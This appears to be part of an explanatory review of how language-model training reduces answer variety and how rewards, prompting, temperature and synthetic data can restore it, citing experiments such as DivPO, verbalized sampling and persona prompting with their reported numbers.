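**Rewards for variety.** A judge can score a set of answers together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose we add one human answer with a new idea and a quality of 6 to the model's ten fundraising answers. The human answer's reward is 6, since all the others differ from it. Each cake sale gets 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 and each sponsored run gets 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The human answer now gets a higher reward than the seven cake sales, despite its lower quality.

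The actual experiments used only the model's own samples, eight for each of 10,000 prompts. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Preference pairs chosen for quality and variety | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Reward for quality times variety | 5.49 | 55.2% |

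The combined reward also gave the best quality, possibly because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds more good ones. DivPO, the method in the third row, would be the easiest to extend to demonstrations. It uses the most unusual of the good answers as the chosen response, so a person's answer could be chosen for being different, as long as it was good enough. Variety has to be measured carefully, though. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) warns that a reward based on distances between pairs of answers can be high even when the answers form only a few tight clusters, if those clusters are far apart.

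The developer can keep a person's ideas and have a model rewrite the prose, as with the rewritten documents in *DoG-Instruct*. The metaphor experiment supports this approach, because the ideas stayed varied when the AI only helped to explain them. Blind ratings rose for native speakers and did not change significantly for non-native speakers. But the experiment tested people's writing, and nobody trained a model on the results. A model trained on such text would probably learn the explanations' shared style along with the varied ideas.

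### Variety that is error, and variety without people

Some of the variety in demonstrations comes from errors and isn't worth keeping. If ten people give eight different heights for Ben Nevis, at least seven of those heights are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's lost variety came from removing errors by measuring variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on following instructions. A developer could therefore screen demonstrations strictly where one answer is right and more loosely where many answers are acceptable.

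Much of a model's variety also survives training, and a better prompt is enough to bring it out. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers together with their probabilities, which they call *verbalized sampling*. On a scale where 100 is the most varied, the score for jokes rose from 30.0 to 62.5, and the score for stories from 22.2 to 34.7. They report recovering about two thirds of the base model's variety. But asking for five jokes at once without probabilities gave 58.8, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that verbalized sampling does no better than asking for all the answers at once.

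Other prompts have had mixed results. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 98.8% of the concepts in a pool of 990 human ideas were unique, compared with 47.8% for GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt. Giving the model a range of personas and asking it to reason first raised its share of unique concepts above the human share, though people still scored higher on a second measure. Dong and Yakura also used personas, one for each of their real writers, but the best model reached 75.3% of the variety of the people who wrote without AI. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings became much more spread out, but the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

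Raising the temperature helps less. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that a higher temperature made stories noticeably more varied only for a model that had SFT but no preference training. In the metaphor experiment, GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 was more varied than any other simulated group, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

Synthetic training data can add variety as well. When a Llama model was trained on the data from *CreativeInstruct* (2026), its stories were still becoming more varied at 12,000 examples, the largest number tested. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes continuing a model's pretraining on a varied collection of creative writing, then training it with a reward for variety. The collection is used only as text to predict, so no judge has to rank it against the model's own stories.
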